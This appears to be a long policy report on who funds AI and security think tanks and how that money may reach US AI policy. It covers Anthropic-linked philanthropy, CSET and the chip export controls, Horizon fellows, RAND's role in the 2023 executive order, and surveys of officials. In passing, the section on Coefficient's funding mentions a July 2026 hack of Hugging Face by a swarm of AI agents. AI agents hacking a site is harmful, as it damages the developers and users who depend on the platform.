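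AI may account for about half of this year's total. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security, and recruiting and training people for the field. Its staff expected to move around $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI grants in 2026, according to their recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of grant, so they don't establish that AI funding has grown sixfold, but it has certainly grown several times faster than any think tank could hire.

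Most of this funding doesn't go to security scholarship. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory that studies how to control AI systems, received $36 million in November 2025, more than three times the combined value of the three RAND gifts. After a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other organisation to analyse how it happened. But technical findings like these end up in reports for governments, and a security analyst without a laboratory has to take many of them on trust. A think tank can therefore depend on evidence that Coefficient paid for even if it has never had a grant from Coefficient.

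### Technology firms

AI companies and their suppliers also fund security institutes directly, though the publicly recorded sums look small. Nvidia is among the technology firms in the lower brackets of CSET's donor list. It makes the chips whose export CSET's analysts study, so even a small gift from it creates a conflict of interest. A technology fortune can also pay for a whole institute. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the US government's National Security Commission on AI, then founded and funded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition with China.

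AI companies spend far more on politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to industry-linked political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. That is about five times what the tracked arms makers gave to fifty think tanks over five years. The donors it lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Some of the groups are super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, and others don't have to name their donors.

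The best-known undisclosed payments of 2026 were also political. In May, WIRED reported that Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, had used undisclosed advertising by influencers on TikTok and Instagram. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the big technology firms, says the network is funded by OpenAI, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The story shows that people in the industry are willing to pay for messages without attaching their names. It did not involve a think tank or a research report, but a nonprofit that can hire influencers this way could presumably commission a policy paper too.

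Technology companies have a longer history of funding academic computing, which supplies much of the evidence on what AI systems can do. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared this funding with the tobacco industry's funding of medical research. They took from the tobacco literature four purposes that such funding can serve: to make the company look socially responsible, to influence the universities it funds, to influence what individual scientists study, and to find sympathetic academics whom the company can use. They then looked for parallels among fourteen large technology firms, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

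NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, had at least two of these firms among its top-tier sponsors every year from 2015, and later more than five. All but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent affiliation to one of the firms. The exception was a workshop on financial services, whose organisers included the heads of AI at four large banks. FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing, received money from at least one of the firms in each of the three years checked.

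This evidence shows how close the relationship is, but not how much it affects research. The companies employ many of the field's best researchers, so a conference that excluded them would lose a lot of expertise as well as money. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the firms set out to influence academics. They point out that the tobacco companies' intentions are known only because lawsuits forced the release of internal documents. The tobacco industry's research council boasted of spending more than $130 million on independent research that had led to nearly 2,600 papers, many of them probably good. It also refused to fund any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. A reader could have read all 2,600 papers without finding evidence of this filtering.

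### What the donors stand to gain

An arms maker or a chip maker has fairly obvious interests, but those of AI-risk philanthropies take more explaining, because their donors are giving money away and many of them sincerely fear the technology.

Moskovitz's case is the best documented. In early 2021 he was a major investor in the first large funding round of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and another big donor to AI safety, led the $124 million round, and Schmidt also took part. The Washington Examiner reported that Moskovitz's stake had grown to about $500 million by 2025 and that he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

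After the transfer, Moskovitz no longer gets richer personally when those shares rise, but his charity has more to give away. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November. If the charity has kept all the shares, they should now be worth at least about $2 billion, before any dilution by new shares. A donor who cares only about doing good still has a reason to want Anthropic's share price to rise, since the charity could then fund more vaccines and safety research.

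It is hard to say which way this interest would push a think tank's conclusions, because a programme officer at Coefficient who wanted to help Anthropic would often struggle to tell which study to fund. Anthropic has urged the US government to keep its controls on chip exports, so research in favour of those controls suits the company. But strict safety rules could either raise its costs and delay its models or burden weaker competitors more. Senator Ted Cruz made the second argument in 2024, when he complained that AI companies were using fellows in government to advance "their own anti-competitive agenda".

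Personal ties between funders and AI companies complicate matters further. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and by February 2025 Anthropic had hired him, as Fortune (2025) reported. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that he led the work on the company's new safety policy, which recommends that AI developers have independent bodies review their safety claims and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky himself raised the problem that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing.

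Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has gone further and accused Coefficient of not funding her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. PauseAI wants to stop the development of more powerful AI, which would hurt Anthropic's business. But a funder with no financial stake in AI companies might also turn down a protest group because it thought research or quiet work with officials would achieve more, so one refusal isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

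### The argument about share prices

In 2026, concern about one donor's shares spread to the whole field. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies was "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding increasingly depends on how much investors think those companies are worth.

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth or shares. In March, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the pledges at $37.8 billion. After the listing in November, Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, put the same pledges at $112 billion. Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the listing price. Nan Ransohoff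 of the payments company Stripe has estimated that wealth from the leading AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to American philanthropy if donors spend a tenth of their new charitable assets each year. Much of that would go to global health, animal welfare and other causes, but even 1 percent of it would be $370 million, more than RAND receives from the US government in an average year.

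Coefficient Giving is already planning around money it doesn't yet have. In July it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says that much of the expected future funding depends on the value of "some extremely volatile assets" and may never arrive. The post doesn't name the assets, but AI shares are the most likely candidate, since Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, had written in March that the AI boom seemed poised to produce a surge of new philanthropy. Coefficient's existing money was already growing, and in December 2025 it reported that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by about half since the end of 2023.

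The field has depended on one volatile fortune before. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, and his foundation promised grants to many nonprofits in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good. When FTX collapsed in 2022, nonprofits that had counted on the grants lost them. Some donations already made were also clawed back because of FTX's fraud. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, has pointed out that this wouldn't happen to donations made from honestly earned equity, even if AI shares crashed. But an institute that has hired staff in expectation of next year's grant could still lose that grant.

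Stan's argument shows that the amount of funding may depend on share prices. The evidence that researchers' conclusions do too is much weaker, but the prospect of funding could plausibly influence them before any money changes hands. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so hardly any of the new wealth can have paid for research yet. Even so, an institute that hopes for a gift next year may already be choosing its words carefully.

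Depending on the same share price also makes the institutes' findings less statistically independent. If twenty institutes expand when AI companies do well and shrink when those companies do badly, the number of warnings about AI will partly reflect the stock market. An official who treats more reports as a sign of more danger could be misled when share prices rise.

### How the funders reply

Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," when asked about the impression that Coefficient is an arm of Anthropic. He said that Coefficient didn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it shared notes and several areas of interest with the OpenAI Foundation. This reasonably answers a charge of favouring one company, but it doesn't address dependence on AI wealth in general, which the OpenAI Foundation has as well.

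Berger's broader defence is that somebody has to pay. He argues that governments move slowly, that their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. He says that organisations such as Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy. Critics of Coefficient's influence don't usually say who else would have paid for this work ten years ago, when most foundations thought fear of advanced AI was eccentric.

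Coefficient has also conceded part of the criticism. In an October 2025 post, it acknowledged holding "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Other donors are now joining it. In an interview with Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, Tuna said the name change marked a new chapter with many donors. More donors would make an institute less vulnerable to losing any one of them. But if the new donors are mostly Anthropic employees who follow Coefficient's advice, they will add money without much variety.

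Some recipients have responded by turning down money. METR, which tests what AI models can do, told Transformer that it accepts nothing from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does accept money from the large AI laboratories.

### Who pays the critics

The people who draw attention to these conflicts have funders too. The Quincy Institute, which started with help from the Koch and Soros foundations, tracks think-tank funding from governments and Pentagon contractors, the funders it blames for a militarised foreign policy. Its tracker leaves out foundations and individual donors, the kind of funder that helped start the institute. Quincy's researchers say they lacked the resources to cover everyone, which is probably true, but their choice of which funders to track reflects their politics. They do rate Quincy on the same transparency scale as other think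 tanks, and give it four stars out of five.

Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, and Transformer disclosed this in its article on Elmore's accusation and Karnofsky's ties. The Washington Examiner, which documented the CSET grants and the Anthropic stake, belongs to the conservative billionaire Philip Anschutz and was investigating a Democratic administration. The Examiner nonetheless acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that CSET's donors weren't necessarily dictating anyone's opinions.

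Technology firms also argue that funding distorts research when it suits them. Google has dismissed research by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, because Google's competitor Oracle funded the group. Abdalla and Abdalla point out the irony that Google was accepting their own premise. Discounting all these critics because of who pays them would be a mistake, since most of what they report is amounts and dates, which readers can check against tax filings or the funders' websites. Readers will find it harder to correct for the critics' choice of what to count.

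### What donor lists leave out

Most think tanks publish donations as ranges, and only a handful of the fifty think tanks, including the Stimson Center, list exact amounts. The Council on Foreign Relations' top corporate membership tier starts at $100,000, so a company that gave that much would appear in the same tier as one that gave $10 million. The Quincy Institute adds up the lower ends of such ranges, so its totals are minimums and the true ranking of donors could differ from the published one.

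The fifty think tanks also reported at least $14 million in anonymous contributions in 2023. Nine anonymous donors gave Brookings just under $4 million in total. Brookings doesn't allow companies or governments to give anonymously, but foundations and individuals may ask to. That distinction made more sense when it was easier to separate a technology company's interests from its founder's charity. Under such a rule, a co-founder of an AI company could pay for AI research without readers knowing.

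Eighteen of the fifty think tanks disclose almost nothing about their funding. One is the American Enterprise Institute, which doesn't publish a list of donors, although a moderator at one of its public events thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support. Such gaps also distort statistics compiled from donor lists. The Quincy Institute reports that 34 percent of think-tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee between 2021 and 2024 came from institutes that name no donors, and that 89 percent came from institutes that take money from foreign governments. The second figure presumably covers only witnesses whose institutes publish their donors, because a figure for all witnesses would require knowing who funds many of the institutes that keep their donors secret.

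Even a complete donor list would rarely connect a gift to a piece of work. It might show that Microsoft supports an institute, but not whether the money paid for a paper on cloud computing, a reception or the rent. Gifts for other work can also free up money for AI research. If a chip maker pays for a programme on Asia, the institute can spend its unrestricted funds on AI instead. House witnesses are an occasional exception, because they are supposed to declare relevant funding on a form. When Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute testified about Replicator, a Pentagon programme for swarms of autonomous drones, he declared funding from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics, which all had a stake in the subject. Readers can at least compare his testimony with what those companies sell, though he might have said the same thing without their money.

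Donor lists don't include the proposals that funders rejected. If money affects research mainly by filtering proposals, the rejections are the best evidence of it, and in the tobacco case they became public only after decades and extensive litigation.

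## Documented cases of funded research reaching AI policy

Donor lists don't show which piece of work a payment bought or what became of it, but hacked emails and freedom-of-information requests occasionally do. Showing that money changed a policy requires evidence that a payer funded an institute, that the money shaped some piece of work, that the work reached officials, and that the officials acted differently because of it. In most of the AI cases, reporters have good evidence that money was paid and that advice reached officials, but much less on whether the money shaped the advice or the advice changed what officials did.

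### A paper for the Emirati embassy

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wrote a study of drone exports for the United Arab Emirates in 2016, which is an example of direct commissioning, though not on AI. The Intercept (2017) obtained the invoice for the $250,000 fee, dated 12 July 2016 and addressed to Ambassador Yousef al-Otaiba, among hacked emails. Missile Technology Control Regime rules then made it hard for the United States to sell large armed drones to the Emirates, and the study argued that the country should be allowed to join the regime. When it was finished, Otaiba thanked Michèle Flournoy, who ran CNAS, and wrote that it would "help push the debate in the right direction", according to Inkstick's *Think Tanks Under the Foreign Influence*. He added that some drone makers wanted a similar conclusion and that the report might support their arguments.

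The record shows who paid, how much, what for, and how the payer planned to use the work. The emails don't show that Otaiba bought the conclusion. CNAS's policy is to keep full control of its work, and its analysts may have believed what they wrote, since many people in Washington thought the Emirates would otherwise buy Chinese drones.

The evidence that the paper changed anything is weak. The Emirates never joined the regime. According to the Washington Institute, the United States instead loosened its own interpretation of the rules, first in 2020 under President Trump and again in January 2025 under President Biden. POGO's *In Victory for Lobbyists, Trump Administration Loosens Drone Export Rules* describes the first change as the result of years of lobbying by defence contractors and foreign governments, and nobody could separate the effect of one private paper from that lobbying. The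 Trump administration approved a sale of drones and F-35 fighters to the Emirates, but according to Air University's *Three Broken Teacups*, the Emiratis halted the deal in December 2021 after American officials attached conditions and pressed them to loosen their ties with China.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of advanced Nvidia chips to the Emirati company G42. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* points out that the approval came after the Emirates' national security adviser had paid half a billion dollars for part of a cryptocurrency business that Trump's family had started with the family of his envoy Steve Witkoff. The order of events doesn't prove a connection, but it suggests that a search for foreign influence on AI policy shouldn't be limited to think tanks.

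### Eric Schmidt's commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president. The government funded the commission, so suspicion fell on the members' private interests. Schmidt, the chairman, was still on the board of Google's parent company when the commission began. The other 14 members included Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, Oracle's chief executive Safra Catz, and senior AI researchers from Microsoft and Google. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were then competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Jason Matheny was also a member, according to his biography at ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that works for the intelligence agencies.

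In its final report of March 2021, the commission asked Congress to double federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion. It also asked for a national research cloud, which would give academics computing power and data, and for tighter controls on the lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips. The commission drafted legislative text for its proposals, which makes them easier to trace into law than most. In the defence act that became law in January 2021, Congress had already ordered a task force to plan the research cloud.

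Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, objected that Schmidt was helping to write federal AI policy while heavily invested in AI companies. Winters also pointed to reporting that Schmidt's philanthropic initiative had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office. Winters worked for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had itself sued the commission for its records in 2019. The government argued that the open-records law didn't cover the commission, but a federal judge ruled in December 2019 that it did. In June 2020 the judge ruled that the commission also had to follow the law on advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings, but the commissioners had already been meeting in private for more than a year.

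The members' jobs, their recommendations and the resulting legislation are all public, but critics are inferring the motive. More federal spending on AI would benefit cloud companies, but a cloud executive who sincerely feared Chinese progress in AI would have recommended it too. The proposed lithography controls don't help distinguish the two explanations, because they would have cost mainly Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, none of which had a seat on the commission. Better access to the commission's records might have shown who argued for what, though minutes rarely record why somebody holds an opinion.

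### CSET and the chip controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Critics on the right and the left have traced these controls to CSET, which at the time depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy for funding.

Matheny, CSET's founding director, worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's research on AI and cybersecurity, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. This law lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies, and the lender usually keeps paying them. The Washington Examiner obtained the paperwork through a freedom-of-information request and published its findings in April 2026. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each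 month. The reimbursement weakens the accusation, because the main worry about such loans is that a donor ends up paying a public official, and taxpayers covered Buchanan's pay.

The Washington Examiner cites a description of Buchanan as one of the "key architects" of the effort to restrict chip exports. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He also noted that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

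The newspaper suggests that the policy served Anthropic, in which Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested and which urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the controls. If this is meant to explain where the policy came from, the dates don't fit. Buchanan had argued in a CSET paper in August 2020, before Anthropic existed, that export controls could reach computing power better than AI's other ingredients. Anthropic may have welcomed the controls without having had any part in creating them.

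The criticism from the left concerns China. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* argues that the October 2022 export controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET, and that institutes like it pushed a hawkish agenda by presenting AI as a new arms race. Its evidence is that senior White House officials had come from CSET and had already spoken and written about using export rules to slow China's progress. This is good evidence that the administration hired people whose views were already public, but weak evidence that CSET directed the controls, since officials who already hold a view don't need their former employer to give it to them. CSET's spokeswoman said in Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that CSET has complete discretion over its projects and recommendations.

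The harder line on China also had other sources. Trump's first administration cut the telecoms firm Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC off from much American technology in 2019 and 2020, and pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of the most advanced lithography machines to China. CSET was new at the time, and the US government would probably have imposed some version of the 2022 controls without it. But officials still had to decide which chips and machines to restrict, and CSET had spent three years studying the supply chain. CSET may have influenced the design of the controls much more than the decision to impose them. The public evidence doesn't show whether it did, because it covers Buchanan's employment terms and not the drafting.

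### Horizon fellows and Senator Cruz's letters

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places dozens of technology specialists in government. Open Philanthropy effectively created it in 2022, according to Bordelon, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. By October 2023, three senators leading on AI legislation (Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young) each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a bill to require companies to hold a licence to develop advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A later count in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, plus others in federal agencies and the White House.

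Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funders have an interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that licensing would burden those two companies most. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

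Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme doesn't pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or steer fellows to particular offices. But Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". Open Philanthropy also said there that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. This is far from requiring applicants to agree with the funder, but they could see what it cared about, and those who shared its interests were presumably more likely to apply.

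Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs them. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on it. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan either. We don't know who drafted either proposal. A senator who already wants chip controls also has a good reason to take on a fellow who understands chips, so the senators' policy views could have led to the placements.

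Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the issue on 1 July 2024. According to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (2024), he wrote to the Commerce and Transportation departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation. He suggested that borrowed staff might have done the work required by President Biden's executive order on AI, because the order gave agencies more than 100 tasks and they had met their early deadlines after hiring only 150 people for AI jobs. He also relied on press reports, including one that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department.

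Cruz concluded from this that large AI companies were shaping policy from the inside. But Moskovitz's own company makes office software, and he is only an investor in Anthropic. Cruz also didn't identify any provision that a borrowed employee had written. His concern about secrecy had more support. In his letter to the Commerce Department, the Senate Commerce Committee noted that agencies don't have to report these staff loans to the government's personnel office. Cruz asked for a list of everyone on loan, with their tasks and written agreements. A full answer would have been better evidence than anything in the letters.

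In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general to investigate whether foreign organisations working on AI should have registered as foreign agents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) singles out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. The Centre had co-hosted a conference in San Francisco, lobbied legislators and officials, and submitted comments, and much of this is ordinary work for think tanks.

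Supporters and critics of Horizon agree that it grew partly because Washington has too few staff who understand the technology. Demand for such staff has outlasted the Biden administration. In 2026 Horizon launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which it mentions in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a horizonlaunchpad guide for people considering AI security work in government.

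### RAND and the executive order

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed the order that Cruz was complaining about. It required companies to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any model had used by then. They had to report how they protected the training process, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it performed in red-team tests, in which people try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster also had to report it.

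RAND had recently begun to receive money for work on this subject. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023, which Matheny, by then RAND's president, put into a training programme and a research fund. It gave another $10.5 million in October, the month of the order, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). By the time Bordelon wrote about the network, Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the April grant, sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny had just joined a trust that helps oversee the company. Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee".

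Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, was the most active in promoting new rules. In April 2023 he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the document wasn't final. On 19 September he made six recommendations in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that testimony from Alstott and others had underscored "the fright that exists in my soul".

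RAND doesn't deny contributing to the order, and accounts differ mainly over how much it wrote. Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed the order. Politico later reported that Alstott and colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on safety and security, whereas a spokesperson said they had made initial recommendations for some provisions. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* (2025), RAND said that its researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked and that Matheny himself had "no role".

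In a September 2024 letter to RAND president Jason Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz, the ranking Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asserted that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI "captures all six" of the recommendations made by RAND researcher Jeff Alstott. The order and the recommendations are both public, so readers can check the claim.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
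|---|---|
| Operators of large clusters (for example, more than 10,000 advanced chips) report them, secure them and check who is using them | Required reports, above a higher threshold, and planned customer checks for foreign users of American cloud services |
| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft | Required developers to report what protection they had |
| Independent assessors review these models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Required developers to report their own test results, with no power to hold a model back |
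| Companies and agencies get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Created no general safe harbour |
| Suppliers of synthetic genes and of the machines that make them verify their customers | Set up a screening framework, binding mainly on federally funded buyers |
| Suppliers screen genetic material above a set length for pathogens | Covered this in the same framework |

The order covered five of the six subjects, usually in a weaker form. Even its reporting rule for clusters, which applied at 10²⁰ operations per second, was looser than Alstott's example. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, could perform roughly one to two times 10¹⁵ operations per second, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, so a cluster needed 50,000 to 100,000 of them before its owner had to report it. That was five to ten times as many as Alstott had suggested.

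The shared figure of 10²⁶ seems to be stronger evidence that RAND influenced the White House, but it has other possible explanations. Alstott described it as several times larger than any system yet built, so someone who wanted a round number just above the existing models might well have chosen it independently. Officials may also have already had the number in a draft when Alstott testified, in which case the White House could have influenced RAND.

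Matheny's earlier testimony is evidence against the idea that the gifts changed RAND's position. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, delivered on 8 March 2023, the month before the first of these two gifts, Matheny (2023) urged senators to consider tracking where AI computing hardware went and what people used it for. The gifts may still have paid for staff to turn such ideas into draft text, but no published record shows which budget covered that work. Views within RAND also differed. Marek Posard, a military sociologist there, told VentureBeat in January 2024 that effective altruism was not "particularly helpful" to AI policy.

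Cruz's letter contains some mistakes that make it less useful as evidence. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, and he described Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic, although VentureBeat had reported eight months earlier that Matheny had left at the end of 2023. Much of the letter is about a separate grievance, RAND's contracts to study misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security. Other members of Congress raised a narrower concern about a possible research partnership between RAND and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the order put in charge of much of the guidance on testing.

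Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Later that year, RAND told Fox News that much of its work now dealt with key parts of Trump's AI plan, including testing, secure data centres and energy. RAND could supply research to both administrations, so its clients' questions may shape its work at least as much as its donors' fears do.

### Selected cases and the missing comparison

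Journalists and senators find these cases by looking for policies that match both a funder's wishes and an institute's advice. They have little reason to write about advice that governments didn't adopt, though these same institutes gave a fair amount of it. For example, Alstott's licensing plan didn't become law, and the Emirates stayed outside the missile regime. A fair estimate of influence would include everything the institutes recommended and compare how often governments adopted their advice with the rate for institutes without such donors. An order with more than 100 tasks will also match the recommendations of many witnesses, and Cruz checked only one witness.

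It is harder still to know what officials would have done on their own. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, told VentureBeat that defence officials had been working on AI risks long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". The company he ran took no philanthropic money, but it sold AI testing and training to the government. Former officials also rarely credit their ideas to others.

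The Trump administration's change of course in 2026 is better evidence, since its officials had little sympathy for these donors. Goldman's *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026) reported that by May they were close to adopting many of the Biden policies they had opposed. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* (2026) attributes this to rapid developments in AI and cybersecurity, and notes that officials had briefly considered licensing. Days later the commerce secretary imposed export controls on Anthropic, which Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described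 as in effect a licensing regime. Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) reported that in September the administration was still attacking effective altruism, the movement behind the earlier proposals, for spreading AI "doom".

This makes it more likely that some of the 2023 policy would have come about without RAND, once the models became alarming enough. But the officials of 2026 could borrow from three years of proposals, many of them from institutes that Open Philanthropy had funded. The people who drafted the new order know which proposals they used, but after the attacks on RAND and Horizon they have a reason to play down any help.

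## What officials, scholars, analysts and donors say when asked

Researchers have questioned officials, scholars, analysts and donors directly, because archives and donor lists record little about which reports changed officials' minds or which topics analysts decided not to propose. Most of the answers predate the current interest in AI, and people who talk about their own independence may want to make themselves look good or get back at someone.

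### What officials find useful

The Teaching, Research and International Policy project (TRIP) at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, surveyed senior American officials in 2011, 2017 and 2022, according to TRIP's *Policymaker Surveys*. The political scientists Michael Desch and Paul Avey designed the first survey. They found contact details for 915 people who had held senior national security posts under President Clinton or either President Bush. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser to two presidents, signed the invitation. Avey and Desch reported in *2011 Policymaker Survey* (2013) that 234 people, about a quarter of the 915, completed the survey. Those respondents had worked in government for 24 years on average, and 44 percent had held posts that required Senate confirmation.

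Almost half said they related arguments from social science to their work at least a few times a week, and only 7 percent said they never did. But most of those who used it said it gave them intellectual background. Only 13 percent said it applied directly to what they were doing.

The table gives the percentage of officials who called each kind of research "very useful" in the first two surveys.

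| Kind of research | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Area studies (close study of particular countries and regions) | 66 | 48 |
| Case studies of current events | 60 | 53 |
| Historical case studies | 54 | 40 |
| Policy analysis | 53 | 64 |
| Quantitative analysis | 18 | 36 |
| Theoretical analysis | 5 | 7 |
| Formal models | 4 | 10 |

Formal models use mathematics to work out how governments would act if they pursued their goals consistently. In 2011, 59 percent of officials called them not very useful or not useful at all, although several said the work of Thomas Schelling, the field's best-known game theorist, had helped. Avey and Desch (2014), in *Policymakers follow pertinent academic research, but see much of it as irrelevant*, noted that officials made an exception for economics and opinion polls. One official's example of useless research was "Any research papers that exceed 10-15 pages".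 The gap between what scholars aspired to and what officials wanted was widest at the top of government and, more surprisingly, among the best-educated officials, according to a London School of Economics blog post (LSE 2014).

TRIP's second survey (2018) covered 625 officials, including people who had worked on trade and foreign aid. The percentage who found quantitative analysis very useful doubled, though the change may only reflect the new mix of respondents. Asked what kept their colleagues from using academic work, 56 percent called lack of time a very significant obstacle and 45 percent called abstraction one, but only 11 percent named too much quantification. In *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy?*, Avey, Desch and colleagues (2021) therefore blame lack of time and abstraction more than statistics.

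The third survey is the weakest. For the *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*, Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (2023) contacted 3,579 officials, and 291 responded, about 8 percent. If officials who like research were more likely to reply, the results overstate how much officials use it, by an unknown amount. The survey opened in November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its list of foreign policy issues did not include AI.

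The first two surveys are also out of date on technology. In 2011 only 15 percent of officials found the natural and computational sciences very useful, compared with 70 percent for history. Officials who now decide about chips and AI-made pathogens would presumably answer differently.

The research officials say they value may also differ from the research they fund. In Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* (2015), Ana O'Harrow and Michael Tierney, who both worked on TRIP, objected that the 2011 respondents were mostly senior people from the Defense Department, whereas junior staff across the government often make more use of scholarship. They were surprised by the officials' coolness towards statistics, because Minerva and similar programmes were paying for a lot of quantitative research. They suggested measuring demand by what agencies fund.

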